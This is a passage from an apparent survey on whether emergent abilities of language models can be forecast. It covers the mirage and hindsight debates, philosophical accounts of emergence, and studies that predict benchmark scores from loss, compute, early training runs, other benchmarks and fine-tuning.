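The error in the second row is for a model that actually scores 50%. For the sharp ability, the forecaster would have predicted 94%, which is far too high, but the estimate of when the ability would arrive was off by only a factor of two, which may be good enough for preparing safeguards. It also hardly matters whether "usable" means 50% or 60%, because reaching 60% takes only slightly more compute. For the gradual ability, the score forecast is much better, but people who disagree about what counts as usable will give very different arrival dates.

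Some thresholds are places where two smooth curves cross. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning helps only if the model is above a certain size. Shah and colleagues explain that scores with written reasoning overtake scores without it at that size, while the average score with written reasoning improves smoothly. A forecaster with both curves could extend them to estimate where they would cross.

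All this requires a link function that still works for larger models. According to the Stanford slides, the argument also needs an underlying scaling law, and many of the abilities people care about may not be smooth functions of token probabilities. As the addition example shows, scores near zero may leave the steep part of the curve almost entirely undetermined.

### The hindsight objection

Shah and colleagues would benefit from the mirage argument, because their safety plan assumes that general capabilities won't make large jumps. They agree that measurement may explain many of the reported cases, but they doubt that this supports their assumption. Their doubt carries more weight because it goes against their interest.

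Shah and colleagues suspect hindsight bias, because researchers may identify the right smooth metric only after seeing the natural one jump. Like Wei, they doubt that forecasters can predict the natural metric from the smooth one. Users also discover new abilities when they find a model useful, which depends on whether its finished answers work. For some measures, such as the pass rate on programming problems, Shah and colleagues see no straightforward smooth alternative.

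Researchers who choose a metric after seeing the results can too easily find one that makes an ability look predictable. BIG-Bench tasks listed 39 preferred metrics. If each had an independent 10% chance of producing a smooth curve by luck, there would be a 98% chance that at least one did. Real metrics overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a smooth curve is still weak evidence of predictability if the researcher could keep trying metrics until one produced it.

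The objection is weaker against the LaMDA test than against the arithmetic one. BIG-Bench already included the Brier score, so Schaeffer and colleagues didn't invent it to remove LaMDA's jumps. Edit distance is also a general-purpose score, and exams commonly give partial credit. Still, the researchers knew which curves had jumped when they chose their metrics.

The best reply is to fix the metric in advance. Before testing a larger model, forecasters could publish the smooth metric, the formula for extending it, the link function and the error they expect. They would then apply the same rules to tasks they hadn't used to choose them, and report both failures and successes. If the forecasts worked, nobody could attribute them to hindsight. Forecasters must commit to the link function because otherwise they might correctly predict an edit distance that can't be used to tell whether the answers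 will be right.

### Older meanings of emergence

In physics and philosophy, emergence usually concerns what someone could derive from a system's parts, not what they could extrapolate from smaller systems. Both uses go back to an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. CSET traces the 2022 paper's definition to a blog post by Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt, who was inspired by that essay.

Anderson (1972) argues in *More Is Different* that knowing the fundamental laws is not enough to work out what large collections of particles will do, even though all ordinary matter obeys those laws. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, 30 years before they explained it.

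One of Anderson's examples follows molecules of increasing size. In ammonia, the nitrogen atom passes back and forth through a triangle of hydrogen atoms, turning the molecule inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does this at a tenth of the rate. In phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, nobody had observed it at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule made by a living organism, with about 40 atoms, never turns inside out, so it stays left-handed or right-handed. Someone measuring the rate would see it decline with size, but would see a change in kind if they recorded only whether each molecule keeps its shape. Anderson argues that larger systems need new concepts, such as handedness, which is useful for describing sugar but not ammonia.

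He also describes the symmetry of a crystal as appearing suddenly and unpredictably, but adds that scientists in the mid-19th century could work out the regularity of crystals partly from observation and without complicated reasoning. So something may be very hard to derive from fundamental laws but fairly easy to anticipate from experience.

In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) gave a more exact definition. He calls a large-scale property of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the starting conditions, but only by simulation. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. One pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, grows wildly and throws off smaller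 moving patterns. The only known way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run it, which showed that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

Weak emergence doesn't depend on human ignorance. Bedau imagines a calculator vastly faster than any person, and argues that it would still have to go through every step. He also argues that people can learn general laws about weakly emergent properties. For example, an observer can watch many random starting patterns and measure how often they soon produce a glider, a small pattern that moves across the grid.

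*Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, a later paper by Bedau, describes two variants of the game. In one, a cell needs exactly three living neighbours both to come to life and to survive, and every starting pattern quickly shrinks to a few small, stable or repeating groups. In the other, the number is two, and nearly every pattern spreads indefinitely in a chaotic mixture. The general outcome is very easy to predict in both variants, but predicting the exact arrangement of cells still requires a simulation.

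Language models seem to fit this account. Nobody knows how to derive a model's abilities from its training text and learning algorithm without running the training. Scaling laws resemble the laws that Bedau's observer finds by watching many games. Developers could therefore accurately forecast scores for an ability that is weakly emergent. Weak emergence also doesn't distinguish abilities that jump from those that improve gradually, because both kinds may be equally impossible to derive without running the training.

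Other philosophers define weak emergence differently. *Varieties of Emergence* calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level, which is closer to how AI researchers use the word. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that the large-scale states must not only require a simulation but also be compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than a full listing can capture them. A grid of random static would not qualify, no matter how hard it was to derive.

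Krakauer and colleagues also put compression at the centre. They would reserve "emergence" for cases in which a model performs a task successfully and its network has formed new, simpler internal variables that explain how. Fluid dynamics is their standard example: engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass, without tracking each molecule. They expect at least some of five signs:

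- a new internal organisation as the system grows
- a rapid transition to a new organisation
- compressed representations that the system itself uses
- a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities
- skills that carry over from one task to another.

For Krakauer and colleagues, a jump in score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. If a network gradually assembles a procedure that works only when complete, its score may jump when the last part is in place, but they wouldn't call that emergence. Nobody designed quartz to produce a voltage under pressure. The effect comes from simple interactions between atoms, and they call this "knowledge-out" emergence. They are especially cautious about systems that learn, such as language models. These are "knowledge-in" systems, which absorb vast amounts of structured information and adjust every parameter in response. A surprising answer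 may reflect what was in the training text, so researchers need to look inside the network.

Their candidates show how demanding this standard is. Researchers trained a network called OthelloGPT only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board without any increase in scale. But another study described that representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the network used it to choose legal moves. They find a result from an image network more persuasive, because the structure of its learned features changed at the same point as the test loss peaked and began to fall again.

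This proposal is about how to use a word, and it doesn't make GPT-3's jump in addition less surprising. But it reverses the usual connection between emergence and prediction. In the 2022 paper, an ability counts as emergent partly because nobody could have predicted it, whereas Krakauer and colleagues value emergence because it gives people a simpler way to predict and control a system. If researchers found such variables in language models, they might be able to predict which new abilities a larger model would gain. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that no theory yet distinguishes tasks that require only a larger model from those that require a new internal organisation.

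## Forecasting right answers from falling loss

Most attempts to predict a larger model's benchmark score start from its loss, because loss is easier to predict. The forecaster predicts the loss from the training compute, then converts it into a score with a link function fitted to smaller models. Wei had said that a smooth measure would be very significant if it helped to predict exact match, and this method is the most direct attempt to use a smooth measure this way.

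### The two steps

The first step usually takes this form:

L(C) = E + A / C^α

C is the training compute, E is the floor below which loss can't fall, and A and α are positive constants fitted to smaller models. Some forecasters use the loss on ordinary text, while others use the loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions. The loss on correct answers is closer to what they want to predict, but they have to measure it separately for every benchmark.

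The second step usually assumes that accuracy follows an S-curve as loss falls:

Accuracy = g + (m − g) / (1 + exp(k × (L − L₀)))

Here g is the score from guessing, m is the highest score a model can reach, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between them, and k sets the steepness. Take a test with four options, so that g is 25%, and let m be 100%, L₀ be 1 and k be 10. If the forecaster predicts a loss that is 0.05 too low, the damage depends on where the model sits on the curve:

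| True loss | True accuracy | Forecast accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 25.5% | 25.8% | 0.3 points |
| 1.00 | 62.5% | 71.7% | 9.2 points |
| 0.70 | 96.4% | 97.8% | 1.4 points |

The first step fails if the larger model's loss departs from the fitted curve, perhaps because its developers changed the training method. The second fails if models with the same loss get different scores, or if the relationship between loss and score in small models doesn't hold in large ones. Any error in the predicted loss also carries over into the predicted score, and its effect is larger where the score changes steeply with loss.

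### GPT-4's coding forecast

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts the company made for GPT-4. One was of the model's loss on OpenAI's own codebase, which wasn't in the training data. OpenAI fitted the loss formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any of the run's partial results, and the prediction was very accurate.

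The other forecast was for HumanEval, the set of 164 programming problems. OpenAI found that this formula fitted the smaller models approximately:

−(average of log pass rate) = A / C^k

where A and k are positive constants. This goes directly from compute to success at coding, so the loss forecast played no part in it. The researchers left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups, according to how well smaller models did on them. They registered their predictions before training finished, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction for the third-easiest group, which OpenAI chose to plot, was very accurate. The others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

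Because OpenAI registered its predictions in advance, the objection about hindsight doesn't apply to them. But they were predictions of the average log pass rate, which is a strange quantity to want. Suppose a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time. Its average pass rate is 45%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 3%. An accurate forecast of the average logarithm therefore wouldn't by itself have predicted GPT-4's published HumanEval score of 67%. OpenAI also restricted the formula to problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts, which excluded any problem that small models couldn't solve at all.

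One task OpenAI found hard to predict was Hindsight Neglect, which came from a competition for tasks on which larger models do worse. It asks whether someone was right to take a bet. The correct answer depends on the bet's expected value, not on how it turned out. For example, a bet with a 10% chance of winning £50 and a 90% chance of losing £20 loses £13 on average, so taking it was a mistake even if the person won. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the solved examples in the prompt are correct but misleading, because every good bet in them wins and every bad bet loses. The model then gets a question about a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won.

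A model that had learned the rule "winning means it was a good bet" would get this wrong, and accuracy fell as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted an even lower score for GPT-4. An S-curve that only rises as loss falls could not have fitted both the decline and the recovery.

### Llama 3's two-step forecast

Meta used both steps to forecast the performance of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) first relates compute to the loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions, and then uses an S-curve to relate that loss to accuracy. On ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, the forecast extrapolated over about four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low.

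That is a long way to extrapolate, but choosing ARC Challenge made the forecast easier. After post-training, the Llama 3 models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters scored 83.4%, 94.8% and 96.9%. The S-curve is almost flat this close to full marks, so even a fairly large error in the predicted loss would barely change the predicted score. The same error could have thrown the prediction off by much more on a test where the largest model scored 60%. Meta also published the forecast with the finished model, so outsiders can't check which choices it made beforehand.

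### Where multiple-choice tests lose information

Schaeffer, who led the 2023 mirage paper, later worked with a larger team on why these forecasts so often fail. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a mark:

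1. Start with the log-probability of the correct answer, out of everything the model might have written next.
2. Undo the logarithm to get a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the options on offer. This gives the correct answer's share among the options.
4. Give one point if the correct answer has the largest share, and zero otherwise.

For each question, the researchers calculated how strongly the result of each step correlated with training compute across the models in a family. A correlation of 1 means that models with more compute always did better on that question. These are the results for ARC Challenge:

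| Quantity | Share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct answer | about 90% |
| Probability of the correct answer | about 90% |
| Share among the options | about 40% |
| Brier score | about 40% |
| Accuracy | lower still |

Undoing the logarithm doesn't change the correlation here, because the researchers used a measure that depends only on the order of the models. The correlation weakens most in the third step, before any threshold is applied. Across their benchmarks and model families, the researchers found broadly the same ordering of steps by correlation in between 82% and 90% of comparisons, depending on the type of correlation.

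The third step makes performance much harder to predict because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong answers. As models improve, they typically give more probability to all the options, since they get better at recognising what an answer looks like. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.004 and the three wrong ones 0.002, 0.001 and 0.001. The correct answer's share is 50%, and the model gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct answer 0.04 and the wrong ones 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. The probability of the correct answer has risen tenfold, the sort of progress that a loss forecast would predict, but its share has fallen to 33% and the model now gets the question wrong.

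Even the share isn't enough to determine the mark. In this example, two models both give the right option 0.4:

| | Right option | Wrong options | Mark | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Second model | 0.4 | 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 | 0 | 0.62 |

With four options, a probability above 0.5 on the right answer guarantees a point, and one below 0.25 guarantees none. Between those values, the mark depends on how the model divides the rest among the wrong options. The Brier score, summed here over all four options, differs less between the two models than the mark does, but it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

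Schaeffer and his co-authors explain why these differences need not cancel out over a long test. On a test of 100 questions, a model that showed the first model's pattern on every question would score 100%, while one that showed the second model's pattern would score zero. In both cases the average probability of the right option is 0.4 and the average probability of a wrong one is 0.2, so a forecaster who predicted both averages perfectly could still be wrong about the score by 100 percentage points.

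This complicates the mirage paper's advice to use continuous scores for forecasting. The 2024 team found that the Brier score, which had made LaMDA's jumps disappear, did not restore the lost correlation with compute, so a smooth score can still be hard to predict. To forecast accuracy, Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of each wrong option on each question as well as the right one. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They left the forecast itself to future work.

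### How often a clean trend appears

The correlations describe individual questions, while most forecasters want the score on a whole benchmark. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at whole benchmarks and were also pessimistic. They re-examined 46 tasks from the study by Gadre and colleagues, whose forecast of an average over 17 tasks had been accurate to within one percentage point. For each task, they asked whether scores improved in a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss:

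Score = a × exp(c × L) + b

where a, b and c are constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, showed this clean trend. On the others, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell (or the reverse), scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed low and then broke upwards. So the same collection of results contains a predictable average and mostly unpredictable tasks.

The 39% figure rests on a slightly strict standard. Lourie, Hu and Cho counted a task as irregular if an S-curve described it better than their formula, because S-curves are difficult to extrapolate. But Meta used an S-curve in its forecast for Llama 3. A forecaster with enough results from the steep part of the curve might do well on some of the tasks they counted as irregular.

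Their other results are more worrying for anyone who relies on the loss on ordinary text, because the choice of text can change the conclusions. The researchers compared models trained on C4 and RedPajama, two collections of mostly web text. They kept the models and their test scores the same and changed only the text used to measure loss. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, the two kinds of model followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, changing the text reversed which training data looked better.

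Small changes to the test also mattered. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of another project, DataDecide, on ten shared tasks. Results on CommonsenseQA followed a clean trend in DataDecide but rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' study, which had offered models fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in DataDecide, apparently because the models' losses were too similar. Lourie, Hu and Cho left a test of social reasoning out of their analysis because one version of it had wrong answers marked as correct. They conclude that forecasting is unreliable under current practice, not that it is impossible, and that forecasters have to check each task in their own setting.

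### Going straight from compute to accuracy

A team at Apple reached a much more optimistic verdict five months later by skipping the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, using one mixture of web text, code and mathematics and one training recipe. They kept the number of training tokens at 20 per parameter and fitted this law to twelve benchmarks:

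−log(Q) = A / C^α

Q is accuracy and C is compute. On multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores zero. Their formula has the same form as the mirage paper's formula for exact match, but they fitted it directly to scores instead of deriving it from the chance of getting each token right.

The law produces an S-shaped rise in the score as compute grows. If α is 0.3 and a model scores 1% with some amount of compute, four successive tenfold increases in compute raise the score to about 10%, 31%, 56% and 75%.

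Krajewski and colleagues fitted the constants to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over the twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. It was 0.7 points on ARC Challenge and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. When they let the number of tokens per parameter vary, a version with separate terms for parameters and tokens had an average error of 1.8 points on the held-out results.

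They also compared the direct law with the two-step method on their own models:

| Method | Average error in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct law | 1.5 points |
| Direct law that allows one bend | 2.0 points |
| Two steps, with a straight-line link | 4.4 points |
| Two steps, with an S-curve link | 4.7 points |

An S-curve fitted well whether the researchers plotted accuracy against loss, log-probability or the Brier score, so the link itself was not obviously the cause of the two-step method's larger errors. They blame those errors on mistakes in the first step growing in the second. Another likely reason is overfitting, because the S-curve link has four constants to fit, on top of those for the loss, while the direct law has only two. Krajewski and colleagues write that the two-step method often fitted the smaller models better than the direct laws did, but their averages show the opposite,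 so overfitting can't fully explain the errors.

A weakness of the direct law is that compute does not reflect what data a model was trained on. When the team trained models on C4 alone, the law still fitted eight general benchmarks, but scores on code and mathematics were no better than chance. A law fitted to the original mixture would have predicted good coding scores for these models. The researchers say that their results depend on the data mixture and recipe, and that they cover only pretraining. Most models people use have also had post-training, which can change the scores considerably.

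### Learned predictors

A forecaster can train a neural network to extend the curves instead of choosing a formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network called NeuNeu on 144 public training runs, which covered six model sizes and 24 sets of training data, with scores on 66 tasks throughout each run. (This is Michael Hu, who also worked on the 2025 study with Lourie and Cho, not the Hu who worked on PassUntil.)

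NeuNeu bases its forecasts on a model's scores from the first 20% of its training and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual words of ordinary text. The researchers didn't average these probabilities because two models can have the same average loss even if one is mediocre on everything and the other is excellent on some text and terrible on the rest.

NeuNeu's forecasts of accuracy over the remaining 80% of training were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for S-curves fitted to average loss. The S-curves did worse even though the researchers gave them the true future loss, so they only had to convert loss into accuracy. NeuNeu also did better on 13 tasks that were not in its training data, although the S-curves were fitted to those tasks. It also gave a range for each forecast, and ranges meant to contain 80% of the true scores contained 77.6%.

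A version of NeuNeu given only a model's past scores achieved about 90% of the improvement over the S-curves, so the individual word probabilities added relatively little. The model's score history was far more useful than its loss. A developer deciding whether to continue a training run can use this history, but a developer deciding whether to start one has no such history. All of these forecasts are for the same model after up to five times as much training, not for a larger model.

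Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also used a smooth intermediate measure but looked for a better one than loss. They had each model read worked solutions written by experts (in practice, by stronger models) and recorded how closely its predictions followed each step. One measure is how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five guesses. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still follow somebody else's solution, so these measures can improve while its score stays flat. The researchers combined ten basic measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens, then chose among the 80 candidates by testing how well each could be extrapolated within the early part of training.

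Patel and colleagues used results from the first 80,000 training steps of one open model with 7 billion parameters to forecast its scores on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as much training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. But the new measures gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. Patel and colleagues call them comparable on the rest, which is too favorable. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the forecast from compute was almost exactly right, while theirs was off by 6.9 points. With 80 candidates and a single training run, it is also hard to know how well the method would work elsewhere. Patel and colleagues acknowledge they haven't tested whether these curves extend from smaller models to larger ones.

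### What small experiments are good for

The first step of the forecast is difficult when the models are very small. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that the loss formula holds down to 4 million parameters, although many researchers had believed that scaling laws break down below about 100 million. It holds only if researchers take unusual care over hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that they choose before training. The team fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. They saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one with 256.

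Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have about a 28% chance of finding a good setting for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. Without extra tuning, small models will tend to look worse than they should, which distorts the slope of any line drawn through their results. The extra tuning takes relatively little compute, because one run with a billion parameters uses as much as 65,536 runs with 4 million, if the training data grow in proportion to the model.

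Careful tuning doesn't make it safe to extrapolate very far, because small models reveal little about the floor, E. Two made-up curves show the problem, with compute measured as a multiple of the smallest model's:

| Compute | 1 + 2 / C^0.3 | 3 / C^0.176 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 0.89 |

Between 1 and 10, the curves differ by at most about 0.04, which is easy to mistake for noise. They diverge beyond that range because the first has a floor of 1 and the second has none. Lourie, Cho and colleagues saw this with real models when they fitted the formula to several independent samples, each with 128 runs at each of four sizes. The resulting curves agreed near the data but diverged far beyond it.

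The choice of floor can even change which design looks best. The researchers compared two places to put the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a manageable range. Placing them before each main block of computation worked better at the sizes they tested. This design stayed ahead at larger sizes if they assumed that both designs had the same floor, but the other eventually overtook it if they estimated each floor separately. They recommend trusting the curves near the data and using other evidence, such as how hard each design is to tune, to predict what will happen further away.

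Lourie, Cho and colleagues think small experiments are useful for improving models even if nobody can forecast the models' abilities. Other researchers had found that models trained on the same data have much the same abilities at the same loss, even if their size or design differs. Lourie's team checked this on a few easy benchmarks and found that the two designs they compared followed the same curve relating loss to performance. A developer who keeps the data fixed can therefore choose the design that reaches a given loss with the least compute, without knowing what a model with that loss will be able to do. Loss doesn't support this comparison when the designs are trained on different data.

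### Why the verdicts differ

The researchers tested different things, over very different distances:

| Researchers | Basis of the forecast | Reach in compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compute | At least 1,000 times | Accurate for most groups of coding problems |
| Meta | Compute, then loss on correct answers | About 10,000 times | Slightly too low on one benchmark |
| Lourie, Hu and Cho | Loss on ordinary text | No forecast, only the shape of the trend | 18 of 46 tasks clean |
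| Krajewski and colleagues | Compute | Up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points of error |
| Hu, Pan and colleagues | First 20% of the same run | Up to 5 times | 2.0 points of error |
| Patel and colleagues | Early part of the same run | About 18 times | 2.4 points of error |

Differences in training data probably account for much of the disagreement. Krajewski and colleagues used the same mixture of data at every level of compute. Lourie, Hu and Cho drew on models trained on several collections of text, and on tests that different teams had set up differently. The 2026 results fit this explanation. In Hu, Pan and colleagues' tests, the S-curves' error was about four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on new runs of familiar ones. Patel and colleagues found that loss on web text poorly predicted how 18 models from different families would rank in reasoning, with an average rank correlation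 of only 0.36, while a combination of their own measures reached 0.81.

This may also explain why Krajewski and colleagues found smooth benchmark scores while Schaeffer and colleagues found noisy results on individual questions. The probabilities of wrong answers don't cancel out over a benchmark, but they may shift gradually as models trained in the same way grow, so the fitted constants can account for their effect. A new data mixture could change how models divide probability among wrong answers, and the old constants would then give the wrong score even if the loss forecast were perfect.

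The definitions of success differ too. A task on which every model scores about 25% has no trend, so Lourie, Hu and Cho would count it as a forecasting failure. But a forecaster who predicted 25% for the next model would be almost exactly right, and including the task would lower an average error like the ones in the table. An average error of two points can also hide one large miss.

The choice of tasks also favoured the optimists. Krajewski and colleagues used twelve popular benchmarks on which their models made clear progress, while the 46 tasks included some from BIG-Bench, where many of the original jumps were found. When fitting the direct law for their forecasts, they also dropped every result less than five percentage points above guessing, because these were too noisy. OpenAI likewise kept only coding problems that its small models sometimes solved. Both teams were therefore forecasting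 how quickly models would improve at tasks they could already do a little.

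## Forecasting from models that score near zero

OpenAI and the Apple team both excluded tasks or results on which their small models showed almost no ability. A developer that badly needs a forecast may have only results like these. If every model it can afford to train scores zero, or no better than guessing, it has no trend to extrapolate.

When small models score near zero, a few lucky answers can greatly change the forecast. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP gets two questions right on a 400-question test, and one trained with 10²¹ gets four. An S-curve from 0% to 100% through those two scores predicts a score of 4% for a model trained with 10²³. If the small models had got one and six right instead, the curve would predict 36%. Luck alone could easily account for the difference. Taking many more samples, as PassUntil does, reduces the effect of luck but takes a lot of compute when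 pass rates are tiny. Researchers have therefore looked for something else that changes while the score stays flat.

### Using other tests as the measure of scale

A model that fails one test usually has useful scores on others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* uses those scores instead of compute to forecast performance. The researchers collected results for 77 public models from 21 families on common benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Three underlying axes accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores, and the first alone for nearly 80%. The researchers interpret the axes as general ability, reasoning and programming.

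A model's accuracy on a new task, A, then depends on its positions on the three axes:

log(A / (1 − A)) = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

Within a model family, each position changes roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, so a plot of many families against compute looks messy. Plotting against ability instead lets a forecaster put all the families on one curve, with many more points near the start of the rise than any single family provides.

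The researchers fitted the formula to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicted the scores of the other 30. On the four "emergent" BIG-Bench tasks, these predictions were much more accurate than predictions from compute. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute because too many of the weaker models already had nearly perfect scores. They also fitted separate curves for maths word problems with and without written reasoning, and both curves predicted the scores of stronger models well.

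"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" published its formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models. The formulas held up, even for Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with about 450 times the compute of Llama 2 7B. Publishing the formulas before testing them is good protection against hindsight. But a model as strong as Llama 3.1 405B probably gets close to full marks on three-digit subtraction, which makes its score on that task easy to predict.

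A more important limitation is that these forecasts predict one of a model's scores from its other scores. The researchers used results from weaker models to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would do on agent tests, which require a series of actions. But they needed GPT-4's results on ordinary benchmarks to place it on the ability axes, so GPT-4 had to exist already. A developer planning a new model would first have to predict its position on the axes from compute, and any error in that position would carry over into the predicted score. The method also needs at least a few models that do slightly better than chance.

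### Moving the jump to weaker models

Fine-tuning can produce a signal when no prompted model beats chance. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained briefly on examples of a task start to improve at a smaller scale than models that only see a few examples in the prompt. Training on more examples lowers that scale further.

The team measured scale by pretraining loss, because models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. They described a score that stays flat and then rises with a bent line:

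Score = B + A × max(L* − L, 0)

Here L is the model's loss, B is the score before the rise, A is the slope, and L* is the loss at which the score starts to rise. L* depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

L*(D) = k × (log D)^α + c

They fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data and fitted all the constants together. They then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt to estimate where the rise would start without fine-tuning.

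Snell and colleagues tested this with OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, using copies of each model saved during training. They fitted the formula to copies of the smallest model and checked it against the other two. On all four benchmarks the predicted starting point was within 0.1 of the true one on the loss scale. They then removed the strongest of the small copies to see how early they could have made the forecast:

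| Benchmark | Compute at the start of the rise, relative to the strongest model needed for a successful forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

These distances are short, and the standard for success was fairly generous. In a separate forecast for the Llama 2 family, the team equated a fall in loss of about 0.15 with going from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters, so an error of 0.1 in loss can mean a large error in model size. The GSM8K figure also counts an early success even though a forecast using slightly stronger models failed.

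The Llama 2 forecast was for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16% of problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They had no Llama 2 model of that size to test the forecast.

It's also unclear why fine-tuning moves the starting point. It may speed up a change that more pretraining would have brought anyway, or it may bring out an ability the model already has. On MMLU, changing the number of examples in the prompt hardly mattered, and training a very small add-on worked about as well as adjusting all the model's parameters. Either way, the method predicts where a score will start to rise, not how high it will go.

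### Opposite trends within one test

A flat average score can hide gains on some questions and losses on others. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the 14,042 questions in MMLU into ten groups by difficulty and tested 56 public models on them. As models grew, scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again, while scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose. The early trends roughly cancelled out, and the overall score rose sharply once both groups were improving.

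Each answer's score was a form of the Brier score that depends only on the right option's share of the probability. One of the hardest questions asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the right answer an average probability of 0.18, less than any other option, and gave 0.29 to an answer that would be right without the word "doesn't". Models that recognise the physics but miss the negation will do worse on this question than models that guess.

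Wu and Lo forecast the jump by dividing the questions into thirds by difficulty. They fitted one polynomial to the easy third and another to the hard third, averaged the two, and converted the result into accuracy with a straight line. On MMLU, this method predicted a sharp rise that an ordinary S-curve missed.

Wu and Lo's forecast depended heavily on already knowing where each benchmark's jump began. They identified that point by eye, then fitted their curves to the models below it. For MMLU the cutoff was about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, and lowering it to 2 × 10²² spoiled the forecast from their main version. The forecast also depended on the choice of polynomial. They used a parabola for the hard questions, and a parabola that has fallen and begun to level off has to rise again. More flexible curves forecast badly.

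Wu and Lo's method of sorting the questions may also have created part of the pattern. They called a question easy if models below the jump did well on it, but weak models can do well for reasons other than ability. One of the "easiest" questions asks roughly what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. Small models' average probabilities fell steadily from the first option, 90%, to the last, 30%, which looks more like a preference for early options or large numbers than knowledge of history. The smallest models have weak preferences, somewhat larger ones have stronger preferences, and the largest start to replace them with knowledge. Sorting questions by whether those preferences were right would produce one group whose scores rise and then fall as models grow, and another whose scores fall and then rise. Wu and Lo didn't see the pattern on three tasks where scores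 improve steadily, which fits either explanation.

### Giving models part of the solution

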